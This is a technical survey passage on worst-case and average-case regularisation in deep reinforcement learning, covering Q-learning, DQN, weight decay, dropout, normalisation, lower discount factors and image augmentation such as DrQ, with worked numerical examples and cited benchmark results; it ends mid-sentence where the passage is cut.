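# Worst-Case and Average-Case Regularisation of Value Functions and State Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning

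## Value functions, representations and the two aims of regularisation

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent what the agent learns. These agents often do very well in the conditions they trained in but much worse after changes that a person would barely notice. A regulariser is anything a designer adds to training to restrict what the network learns, in the hope of better results outside the training data. Designers use some regularisers to get good average results over a range of conditions and others to get a tolerable result in the worst condition within a stated set, and these two aims can favour different agents.

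### The task and the Q-function

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ that say how likely each next state $s'$ is after action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the actions in every state. The return is the sum of rewards from some time onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

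$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definitions of the value function and the Q-function. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ after that. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away contributes about 37% of its undiscounted value to the return.

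The best achievable Q-function, written $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available next. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning approaches $Q^*$ by repeating a Bellman update after each observed transition:

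$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the Bellman error, which is the target (the reward plus the discounted best next estimate) minus the current estimate, and $\alpha$ is the step size. For example, if the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$ and the error is 1.4. A step size of 0.1 moves the estimate to $5 + 0.1 \times 1.4 = 5.14$.

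A table of such estimates works when there are few states. It is hopeless for an Atari game, where each screen is an image of 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a convolutional network, the deep Q-network (DQN). It takes in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and puts out one value estimate for each possible action. With nothing to learn from except pixels, score and the end of each game, it beat all previous methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Training minimises the squared Bellman error:

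$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's current weights, $\theta^-$ older weights, and $D$ the replay memory, a store of past transitions. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the algorithm trains on random draws from $D$, which also lets it use each transition many times. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the form that became standard, in which a separate target network holds $\theta^-$ and the algorithm periodically overwrites $\theta^-$ with $\theta$.

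Unlike the fixed labels of ordinary supervised learning, the targets in this loss contain the network's own estimates, so an error at one state enters the training targets of the states that lead to it. The maximum makes this worse because it tends to select estimates that are too high. Some regularisers counter this overestimation by averaging several estimates or taking the lowest.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the other common algorithm in this literature, trains the policy network directly and uses a value network only to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected.

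### What a state representation is

The encoder $\phi$ in a deep agent's network turns an observation $o$ into a vector $x = \phi(o)$, called the state representation, and the remaining layers compute values or action probabilities from $x$ alone. In the original DQN, the natural choice for $x$ is the output of the last hidden layer, which has 256 numbers computed from an input of 28,224 pixel values. Two observations with the same vector get the same value estimates, so the agent can respond only to differences in the world that the representation preserves.

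Echchahed and Castro illustrate this with a self-driving car. A good encoder discards the colours of buildings, which have no bearing on navigation, and keeps the positions of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights. They also want the representation to be continuous, meaning that nearby vectors should have similar values, because a network can then extend what it has learned to new states close to old ones. The vector should contain enough information for the agent to reach the optimal policy, but not so much that learning is slow.

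### Fitting the states already visited

The DQN loss is an average over the states in the replay memory, which the agent has already visited. The loss doesn't directly constrain the Q-function in other states, so the estimates there are the network's extrapolations. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counts this among the root problems of the field, noting that an agent can explore only a portion of the states in a large MDP and that this biases the learned value function. The bias also reinforces itself, because the agent uses its value estimates to decide where to go next.

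In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 grid mazes. The best agents reached the highest possible training reward in every case, but their reward on new mazes varied widely, and with only 10 training mazes it was poor throughout. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes, keeping the flips fixed for each maze, so that no general rule could predict which objects were good. On the smaller training sets the agents still came close to the maximum, which they can only have done by memorising individual mazes. Random starting positions and randomly repeated actions, two common precautions, did not reliably prevent such memorisation.

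Adding a few hundred training levels does not eliminate overfitting either. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game that can generate a practically unlimited number of levels, and trained PPO agents on different numbers of them. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000.

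Besides memorising levels, an agent can learn a general rule that rests on the wrong feature. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's height almost as well as the ball's to decide where to move. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe agents that learned to rely on the paddle and play worse when the opponent stands still, although this makes the game no harder. They tested agents and people on 15 such altered games. Human players improved on 13 of them. IMPALA, the most resilient of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its performance on 10, and the others lost more. The researchers chose these 15 alterations because most agents did badly on them, so the results are not typical of alterations in general, but every type of agent also did worse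 on a wider set of alterations across 17 games.

### The generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of related tasks by giving each one a context $c$ that stays fixed for an episode. A context may be the random seed of a game level, or the lighting and road surface for a car. Write $R(\pi,c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. The generalisation gap is the mean return over the training contexts minus the mean return over the test contexts:

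$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{train}}[R(\pi,c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{test}}[R(\pi,c)]$$

A weakness of this measure, as Kirk and colleagues point out, is that a policy that acts at random probably has a gap of zero. A regulariser can likewise shrink the gap just by lowering the training return, without improving the return on the test levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods on test return first and using the gap as a supplement.

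A generalisation gap, the difference between an agent's returns on training levels and on unseen levels, means little without those returns and the rule the agent uses to choose actions at test time. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with random play on ProcGen, a suite of games with generated levels. In the game heist, agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels against 3.15 for random play, a difference within the noise. Longer training raised their return on the training levels to 6.94, about twice the random score there, but did not improve their return on unseen levels. In the game miner, agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled from their action probabilities. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the 1.17 of random play. Most of these agents trained for 8 million steps,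 about a third of the usual amount, and fully trained agents may depend less on how they choose actions.

### An average and a minimum

Both terms of the generalisation gap are averages, and so is an average-case objective, which is the expected return over a probability distribution $p$ of conditions. A worst-case objective is the lowest return over a set of conditions, called the uncertainty set $U$.

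$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\,[R(\pi,c)] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{c \in U} R(\pi,c)$$

The minimum runs over conditions only. Within each condition, $R(\pi,c)$ is still an expectation, so an unlucky episode in an easy condition does not count as the worst case.

Take four equally likely conditions and two policies.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Mean | Minimum |
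|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Policy B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Policy A has the higher mean and policy B the higher minimum. Changing the probabilities of the conditions affects only the means, and A's stays higher until the probability of condition 4 exceeds 40%. The minimum depends on whether the uncertainty set includes condition 4, however rarely that condition occurs. Without condition 4, A's minimum rises to 100. Choosing the uncertainty set is therefore the most consequential decision in a worst-case method, and designers often have little evidence about where its boundary should lie.

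The worst-case objective can also be written as an average, because the minimum over $U$ equals the lowest mean that any probability distribution over $U$ can produce. A distribution reaches that mean by putting all its weight on the worst condition. Minimax regret is a milder criterion that minimises the largest shortfall between the agent's return in a condition and the best achievable return there. If A and B are the only policies available, A's largest shortfall is 60, in condition 4, and B's is 40, in each of the others, so B is again preferred, by a smaller margin. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) rewrites minimax regret in a similar way, as an expected regret over levels that an adversary draws from a distribution. It also notes that exact regret is difficult to use in practice because it requires an optimal policy for every level.

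An uncertainty set can contain altered observations, rewards or transition probabilities. For observations, the usual set contains every image or sensor reading within a perturbation radius $\epsilon$ of the true one. In the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), an adversary picks an observation from that set while the true state stays the same. For transitions, *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes a common construction in which designers estimate the transition probabilities from samples, then allow every alternative within a budget $\kappa$ of the estimate. They treat each state and action as a separate problem because the general problem is intractable.

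The same paper raises the standard objection that worst-case analysis is overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. In the table, B gives up 40 points in three of the four conditions to protect against a bad result in the fourth. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a return of 0 means, which in a video game is a lost life. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that in robotics, driving and clinical trials, a policy learned in an idealised environment may fail catastrophically after small changes to that environment.

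### Evidence for looking at the worst case

Trained agents can behave like Policy A. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, which Ruderman, Everett and colleagues presented at a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR 2019, studies agents that navigate generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. Agents had recently reached human-level results on this task, averaged over mazes. The researchers searched for maze layouts on which the agents did badly, rather than testing them on more random mazes. They found layouts, some of them surprisingly simple, where the agents failed to reach the goal at all. Other agents, including some with quite different architectures, also failed on these mazes. This suggests that the failures more likely come from something the agents share, perhaps the distribution of training mazes, than from an accident in one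 network.

Random testing is a poor way to find such cases. If an agent fails on one maze in a thousand, a test on 100 random mazes has about a 90% chance of missing every failure, and the failures barely change the mean return. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard evaluation is highly inefficient at detecting rare catastrophes and liable to create a false sense of safety. The maze search proves that bad mazes exist but not how often an agent would meet one, so someone who cares only about the mean could accept every result in the study and still prefer policy A.

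### Where a regulariser can act

Korkmaz sorts regularisers into data augmentation, which varies the observations during training, direct regularisation of the learned function, and adversarial training, which exposes the agent to the most harmful changes an optimiser can find. The survey describes regularisation of both state representations and value functions as ranging from worst-case to average-case. The categories partly overlap. Shifting an image by a few pixels is augmentation, an average-case method, if training picks the shift at random, but the same shift may also arise in adversarial training, a worst-case method, where an optimiser picks whichever shift is most harmful.

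Regularisers also differ in which part of the training computation they change. They can act on the weights $\theta$, for instance by adding a penalty on their size to the loss. They can act on the inputs by cropping, recolouring or adversarially perturbing the observation before it reaches the encoder. They can act on the representation $x$ through an extra loss term that pulls together the vectors of states that call for similar behaviour, or that limits how far $x$ moves when the observation changes slightly. Finally, they can act on the value target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$. A designer can lower $\gamma$, replace the single estimate with the mean or minimum of several, or compute the target under the least favourable transition in an uncertainty set. Because each target contains the estimate for the next state, changing the target at one state also affects the estimates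 for all the states that lead to it.

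## Weight penalties, dropout, normalisation and lower discounts

The first regularisers used in deep reinforcement learning came from supervised learning. They act on the network's weights and hidden units, need no uncertainty set, and are used mainly to raise average returns. Lowering the discount factor changes the value target, but it is grouped with them here because under some conditions it has exactly the same effect as penalising large value estimates.

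### Penalising large weights

L2 regularisation, or weight decay, adds the squared size of the weights to the loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$$

A gradient step on this loss is $\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta)$, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction unless the gradient of $L$ offsets the shrinkage. Small weights limit how sharply the output can change between similar inputs. Memorising individual screens tends to require sharp changes, while a rule that holds on many screens persists because the data from those screens keep producing gradients that offset the shrinkage.

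In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested this on the alternative modes that Atari's designers built into their games. They trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default version of four games, then ran it without further training in nine altered versions. The regularised agent combined L2 with light dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table gives mean scores over five runs, beside the scores of a DQN trained in the altered version and of a player that repeats one action throughout.

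| Altered version | Plain DQN | Regularised DQN | DQN trained in that version | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and denser traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, the same with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway, cars that vary their speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero, mode 1 (later start) | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |
| Hero, mode 2 (still later start) | 33.9 | 30.0 | 326.1 | 12.0 |
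| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider ship | 140.4 | 146.0 | 698.5 | 180.9 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |

Regularisation raised the mean score in seven of the nine versions, though often by less than the spread between runs. In the first two Freeway versions, the regularised agent beat a DQN trained from scratch on the same version, but it scored about the same as a player that repeats one action, so it may have learned little more than to keep moving up. The third Freeway version is better evidence because the regularised agent scored 20.6, far more than repeating one action earns, and its score hardly varied between runs.

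The penalty also lowered scores in the default games. After 50 million frames, the regularised agent scored 34.1 in Breakout against 72.5 for plain DQN, and 6,506 in Hero against 9,034. The generalisation gap in Breakout fell from 29 points to 3, but the score in the altered version fell too. With twice the training, the regularised agent nearly caught up in default Breakout but fell further behind in Space Invaders, scoring 617 against 927. Larger penalties hurt training in Freeway, where Farebrother and colleagues had tuned the settings, and high dropout rates could leave the score flat in both training and testing.

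The regularised weights were a better starting point for further training. After another 50 million frames in the altered Breakout, an agent that started from them scored 96.1, compared with 69.1 from unregularised weights and 67.6 from random ones. In the first Hero variant, the corresponding scores were 4,105, 497 and 1,425, although the runs varied widely.

Weight decay can also help when the training and test environments are the same. *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared six regularisers on nine simulated robot tasks, testing each agent in the environment it had trained in. The study used three on-policy algorithms (PPO, A2C and TRPO), which learn only from data collected by the latest policy, and one off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay memory. It counted an improvement when the mean return minus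 one standard deviation exceeded both the unregularised mean and a minimum threshold. By that rule, L2 on the policy network improved 53% of the combinations of task and algorithm, the most of any regulariser, and it clearly hurt none. With PPO on the Humanoid task, it raised the return from 3,485 to 8,148. The baseline used default settings under which PPO learned poorly, so L2 may partly have compensated for bad tuning, but it also performed best overall when the researchers sampled other settings.

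The effect of a weight penalty depends heavily on which network it is applied to. Liu and colleagues compared the options on six tasks and found that L2 improved 58% of cases when applied to the policy network, 17% when applied to the value network, and 38% when applied to both. They did not establish why. All four algorithms already had other ways of stabilising the value estimates, such as multi-step returns, which may have reduced the benefit of penalising the value network's weights.

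### Dropout, normalisation and random actions

Dropout sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability $p$ at every training pass, which keeps the network from relying on a few units. Normalisation instead controls the scale of the units' outputs:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $h$ is a unit's output and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In batch normalisation, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that unit over the current batch of inputs. Because these vary between batches, the method also adds noise, which can act as a regulariser. Layer normalisation takes the mean and variance over all units in a layer for a single input, so it adds no noise, but it does limit the length of the feature vector, apart from a learned rescaling. If a value estimate is the product $w^\top x$ of final weights and features, it cannot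 exceed $\|w\|\,\|x\|$, so limiting $\|x\|$ also limits how large the estimate can get in states the agent has not visited.

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on 500 levels of CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels. The unregularised agent solved 99% of those but only 80% of new ones. L2 worked best with a weight of $10^{-4}$ and dropout with $p = 0.1$. Both narrowed the gap between training and new levels, but dropout narrowed it less, even though the dropout agents trained for twice as long. Batch normalisation significantly improved performance on new levels. Combining it with L2 and data augmentation was only slightly better than using one method alone, so the researchers inferred that all three may address similar causes. Without regularisation, an agent trained on 2,000 levels solved 91% of new ones.

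Randomness in the agent's behaviour helped more than any of the methods from supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues made some agents take a random action now and then, and gave others a larger entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln \pi(a|s)$$

With two actions, a policy that chooses evenly between them has entropy 0.69, and one that splits 90:10 has entropy 0.33. The training objective adds the entropy times a small coefficient, 0.01 in the researchers' baseline, so making the policy more certain improves the objective only if the other terms rise by more than the entropy term falls. The agent then visits more varied states and is slower to settle on behaviour that works only on its training levels. An entropy bonus also protects against one kind of worst-case change in rewards, but designers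 mostly add it for exploration. Neither form of randomness combined well with the other regularisers, and the researchers did not know why.

In Liu and colleagues' robot tasks, the entropy bonus improved results in 44% of cases. With PPO on Humanoid, it made the policy far more random but raised the return only from 3,485 to 3,805. L2 raised the return much more, so its benefit there cannot come from randomness alone. In the same study, dropout clearly lowered the return in 44% of cases and batch normalisation in 67%. Nearly all of these cases used on-policy algorithms.

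### When the noise gets into the data

Unlike in supervised learning, noise inside an agent's network can alter the training data, because the network chooses the actions that produce it. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) describe how dropout may switch off units at a bad moment and cause an action that ends the episode, so the agent never observes later rewards. They add that dropout makes the value network's output noisy, which makes the agent's learning targets noisy too.

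Dropout causes a further problem in PPO, which weights each sample by the ratio $\pi(a|s)/\pi^r(a|s)$ of the action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. If dropout switches off different units when each probability is computed, the ratio varies even when the weights are identical. TRPO rejects any update that moves the policy too far in one step, and Liu and colleagues found that policy dropout made it reject every update from the start.

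Selective noise injection, the remedy of Igl and colleagues, suspends the noise wherever it does not serve regularisation. For dropout this can mean keeping the same units switched off throughout. The agent collects data and estimates values with the noise suspended, and then updates the policy with a mixture of two gradients:

$$g = m\,g_{\text{suspended}} + (1-m)\,g_{\text{noisy}}$$

The term $g_{\text{suspended}}$ keeps the probability ratios steady, while $g_{\text{noisy}}$ preserves the regularising effect.

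They paired this with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the state representation can retain about the observation. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the representation, and the policy receives a random sample $z$ from that distribution. The loss adds a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from a standard normal distribution. For one component with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is

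$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln\sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

A component with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every observation adds no penalty and carries no information. A precise signal with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$ adds a penalty of about 3.8. The encoder therefore lowers the total loss by encoding only details that improve the choice of action enough to outweigh the penalty they add. If the policy always uses the mean instead of a sample, the penalty acts as an L2 penalty on the representation rather than on the weights.

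Igl and colleagues tested the combination in a grid world where the agent must cross one to three rooms in a new random layout each episode. With it, the agent solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones. The other fully trained agents solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. Because the layouts are always new, the test measures whether an agent can learn a general rule at all, not how much performance it loses outside a fixed training set.

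Igl and colleagues then trained on the same 500 CoinRun levels as Cobbe and colleagues and tested on new levels of the highest difficulty. With weight decay and data augmentation already in use, adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered the test return. Batch normalisation did worst, although it had been part of the best combination in the earlier study, and they suspect that it interacts with weight decay. The bottleneck with selective noise injection, using an equal mixture of the two gradients, did best. These results come from only three random seeds.

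A bottleneck that is too strong can stop the policy from learning anything, so *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raises $\beta$ gradually during training. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the resulting policy coped with physical parameters more than ten times those in training. CartPole's state has only four numbers. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that learn from images, but the method also helped on a simulated humanoid.

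### A lower discount as a penalty on values

Designers often train with a discount factor below the one that defines the task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten steps away counts for 90% of its value, and with $\gamma = 0.8$ for 11%. Reducing the weight of distant rewards biases the estimates, but it also makes them less noisy when data are scarce, because distant rewards depend on many uncertain transitions.

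Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed exactly what penalty the lower discount amounts to in temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that train an estimate towards the reward plus the discounted next estimate. Let $\gamma_e$ be the task's own discount factor and $\gamma < \gamma_e$ the one used in training. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the update is

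$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]\nabla V(s)$$

where the algorithm treats $V(s')$ as a constant. Taking the factor $\gamma/\gamma_e$ out of the bracket gives

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r + \gamma_e V(s') - \frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}V(s)\right]\nabla V(s)$$

The last term in the bracket splits into $-V(s)$ and $-\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)$. Since $V\nabla V = \frac{1}{2}\nabla V^2$, the second part is the gradient of a penalty on the squared value:

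$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha'\left[\xi r + \gamma_e V(s') - V(s)\right]\nabla V(s) - \alpha'\,\nabla\!\left[\lambda V(s)^2\right]$$

$$\alpha' = \alpha\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}, \qquad \xi = \frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

In the earlier Q-learning example, the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the next estimate is 6, the training discount is 0.9 and the Bellman error is 1.4. If the task's own discount is 0.99, then $\xi = 1.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. The new bracket is $1.1 + 5.94 - 5 = 2.04$, and the penalty's gradient subtracts $2 \times 0.05 \times 5 = 0.5$, leaving 1.54. The step size is smaller by a factor of 1.1, and $1.54 / 1.1 = 1.4$, so the update is the same as before.

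The equivalence requires the penalty, the rescaled rewards and step size, the same starting weights, and a next-state estimate that is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Amit and colleagues prove it for estimating the value of a fixed policy and extend it to several related algorithms. The algebra also holds for DQN's loss, because the maximum over next actions comes from the frozen target network.

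Like the loss, the penalty applies only to states in the data, and it has the most effect on those the agent visits often. It is equivalent to ordinary L2 regularisation of the weights only in special cases, such as a table of values with equally frequent states, or a linear function whose features are uncorrelated and of equal scale. The penalty pulls value estimates towards zero, so it raises them where returns are negative, whereas pessimism would lower them.

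In 1,000 random four-by-four grid worlds, a lower discount substantially reduced the error of the value estimates when there was little data, and L2 regularisation did about as well. Both helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the process mixed slowly, meaning that a short trajectory gives little information about where the agent spends its time in the long run. Sham Kakade had earlier found in theoretical work that a lower discount introduces less bias when mixing is fast, so slow mixing increases both the benefit of a lower discount and the bias it introduces.

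Amit and colleagues also trained the actor-critic algorithm TD3 on simulated robots, with at most 200,000 steps of experience and 20 random seeds per setting. With the full 200,000 steps, discounts around 0.99 were best. With fewer steps, lower discounts were usually best, down to 0.8 on the four-legged Ant. L2 regularisation of the value network did better than a lower discount in some tasks and worse in others. The researchers recommend searching for the discount separately for each task and amount of data.

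### Normalised value networks and loss of plasticity

The studies from 2018 to 2020 mostly treated regularisation as a way to stop agents memorising levels or overfitting small amounts of data. By 2025, much of the work on value networks aimed to preserve their ability to learn. A network loses plasticity when long training makes it worse at fitting new targets. Value learning is especially prone to this because the targets shift as the policy and the estimates change. Extra gradient updates on the same experience can speed up learning, but they also worsen the loss of plasticity. The newer studies mostly measure how fast agents learn in their training environment, so their gains provide little evidence about the generalisation gap.

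One cause is growth in the weights. In a normalised layer, multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the output unchanged, so only their direction matters. If the weights grow tenfold, a step of the same length turns them through about a tenth of the angle, so the effective learning rate falls even though the chosen learning rate stays the same. Weight decay counteracts this growth, but its strength must be tuned while the data and targets shift.

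*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) removed that tuning. Its network, SimbaV2, keeps its feature vectors at length 1 and rescales its weight vectors to length 1 after every update. Over 57 control tasks, it averaged a normalised score of 0.892, against 0.780 for its predecessor Simba, which used layer normalisation and weight decay. On the harder tasks, Simba stopped improving beyond one or two updates per environment step unless the researchers periodically reset its weights. SimbaV2 kept improving up to eight updates per step, and resets made it slightly worse. Part of its higher score comes from a different value loss and rescaled rewards. However, a version with those changes but without the length constraints did not benefit from more updates, so the constraints seem to matter for plasticity.

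*XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt et al., 2025) performed about as well as SimbaV2 on 55 tasks with sensor readings as input, using roughly 4.5 times fewer parameters. It combines batch normalisation, weights of fixed length, and a value loss that treats the return as a set of categories. Without the fixed length, the weights grew and the effective learning rate drifted towards zero. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation reduced performance more than any other change tested. Adding weight decay made no significant difference, as one would expect when every update already resets the weights' length.

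Earlier attempts to use batch normalisation had failed, and Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of the difference between those failures and this success to the choice of normalisation statistics. A batch-normalised network can use the mean and variance of the current batch, or stored averages from earlier batches. Stored averages suit a finished image classifier, but they go stale in reinforcement learning because the agent's network and data keep changing. The researchers added batch normalisation to C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, and tested it on 26 Atari games. The score averaged over training was 48% of the unnormalised agent's when the value target used stored averages, and 154% with current-batch statistics.

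The choice between stored averages and current-batch statistics also matters when the agent selects actions. In PQN, a form of Q-learning with no replay memory or target network, an agent that used stored averages for both actions and targets played Pong at random level, while one that used current-batch statistics for both did about as well as an agent with layer normalisation. Over 26 games, the batch-normalised agent had a somewhat higher human-normalised score than the layer-normalised one (4.59 against 4.14), but the two were level under a different loss. The finding may help to explain why batch normalisation worked for Cobbe and colleagues, whose agents used current-batch statistics during training, and failed for Liu and colleagues, whose agents acted on stored ones. It also counts against switching to stored averages, one of the options Igl and colleagues suggested for suspending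 batch noise.

Batch normalisation also gave the C51 networks fewer dormant units, which hardly respond to any input, and features that varied in more independent directions. At four updates per environment step, the unnormalised network was the worst on both measures, and its score declined with more updates. With batch normalisation and fixed-length weights, the score averaged over training reached 11.5 times that of the basic agent at eight updates per step and stayed there at twelve, though this version also used a decaying learning rate.

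Other recent results suggest that the benefit of normalisation depends on the task. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies agents that learn corrections to an existing controller. On a peg-insertion task, the agent failed almost entirely without normalisation in its value network, and layer normalisation and unit-length features fixed this about equally well. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025), the policy network was small and the value network tended to underestimate returns. Several regularisers, including layer normalisation, weight decay and resets, reduced the underestimation but did little to improve performance.

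An agent can perform worse even when its value network looks healthier. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) describes SAC agents trained on the Walker2d walking simulation with four updates per step, and a monitor that flags runs whose value estimates grow suspiciously fast. The monitor flagged 17 of 32 runs with a plain value network and none of the 32 with layer normalisation, which also left almost no dormant units. But in the pairs of runs where it flagged neither network, the normalised agent's final return was about a third of the plain agent's.

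## Training on altered observations

Data augmentation alters the images an agent learns from and leaves the recorded actions and rewards as they were. The designer picks a family of alterations $f(s,\nu)$, such as shifts, in which the parameter $\nu$ sets the size and direction. The designer also picks a distribution $p$ from which training draws $\nu$. The loss then becomes an average over alterations:

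$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu \sim p}\left[L(\theta; f(s,\nu))\right]$$

Adversarial training would replace the expectation with a maximum over $\nu$. Weight decay and dropout assume little about the task. Augmentation assumes that the alteration doesn't change what any action is worth, which Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, write as

$$Q(s,a) = Q(f(s,\nu),a) \quad \text{for all } s, a, \nu$$

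If altering an image doesn't change its correct values, augmentation can turn each recorded image into many training images with those same values. Otherwise, it puts errors into the training data.

### One update of DrQ

Data-regularised Q (DrQ), a method from Kostrikov and colleagues, works with any algorithm that learns a Q-function from a replay memory. They combined it with SAC on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks scored from 0 to 1,000, and with a variant of DQN on Atari.

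Each update starts with a batch of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the replay memory. The algorithm pads each 84 by 84 image with four pixels on every side, repeating the edge pixels, and cuts a random 84 by 84 window from the result. The window has nine positions along each axis, so there are 81 possible shifts. The agent still acts on unshifted images. Selective noise injection similarly turns off the noise while the agent collects data.

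The algorithm then computes the target from $K$ differently shifted copies of the next image:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(f(s',\nu'_k),a'_k;\theta^-)$$

Here $a'_k$ is the action that the policy chooses on seeing the $k$-th copy, or the highest-valued action in the case of DQN. SAC adds an entropy term, which this formula leaves out. Finally, the algorithm compares the target with the estimates for $M$ shifted copies of the current image:

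$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(Q(f(s,\nu_m),a;\theta) - y\right)^2$$

All the shifts are independent draws. Kostrikov and colleagues set $K = M = 2$ on the Control Suite and $K = M = 1$ on Atari.

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the two copies of the next image get estimates of 6.4 and 5.6. Their mean is 6, so the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. If the two copies of the current image get 5.2 and 4.8, the squared errors are 1.44 and 2.56, with a mean of 2. Had both copies received 5, the loss would have been 1.96. The extra 0.04 is the variance of the two estimates, and in general

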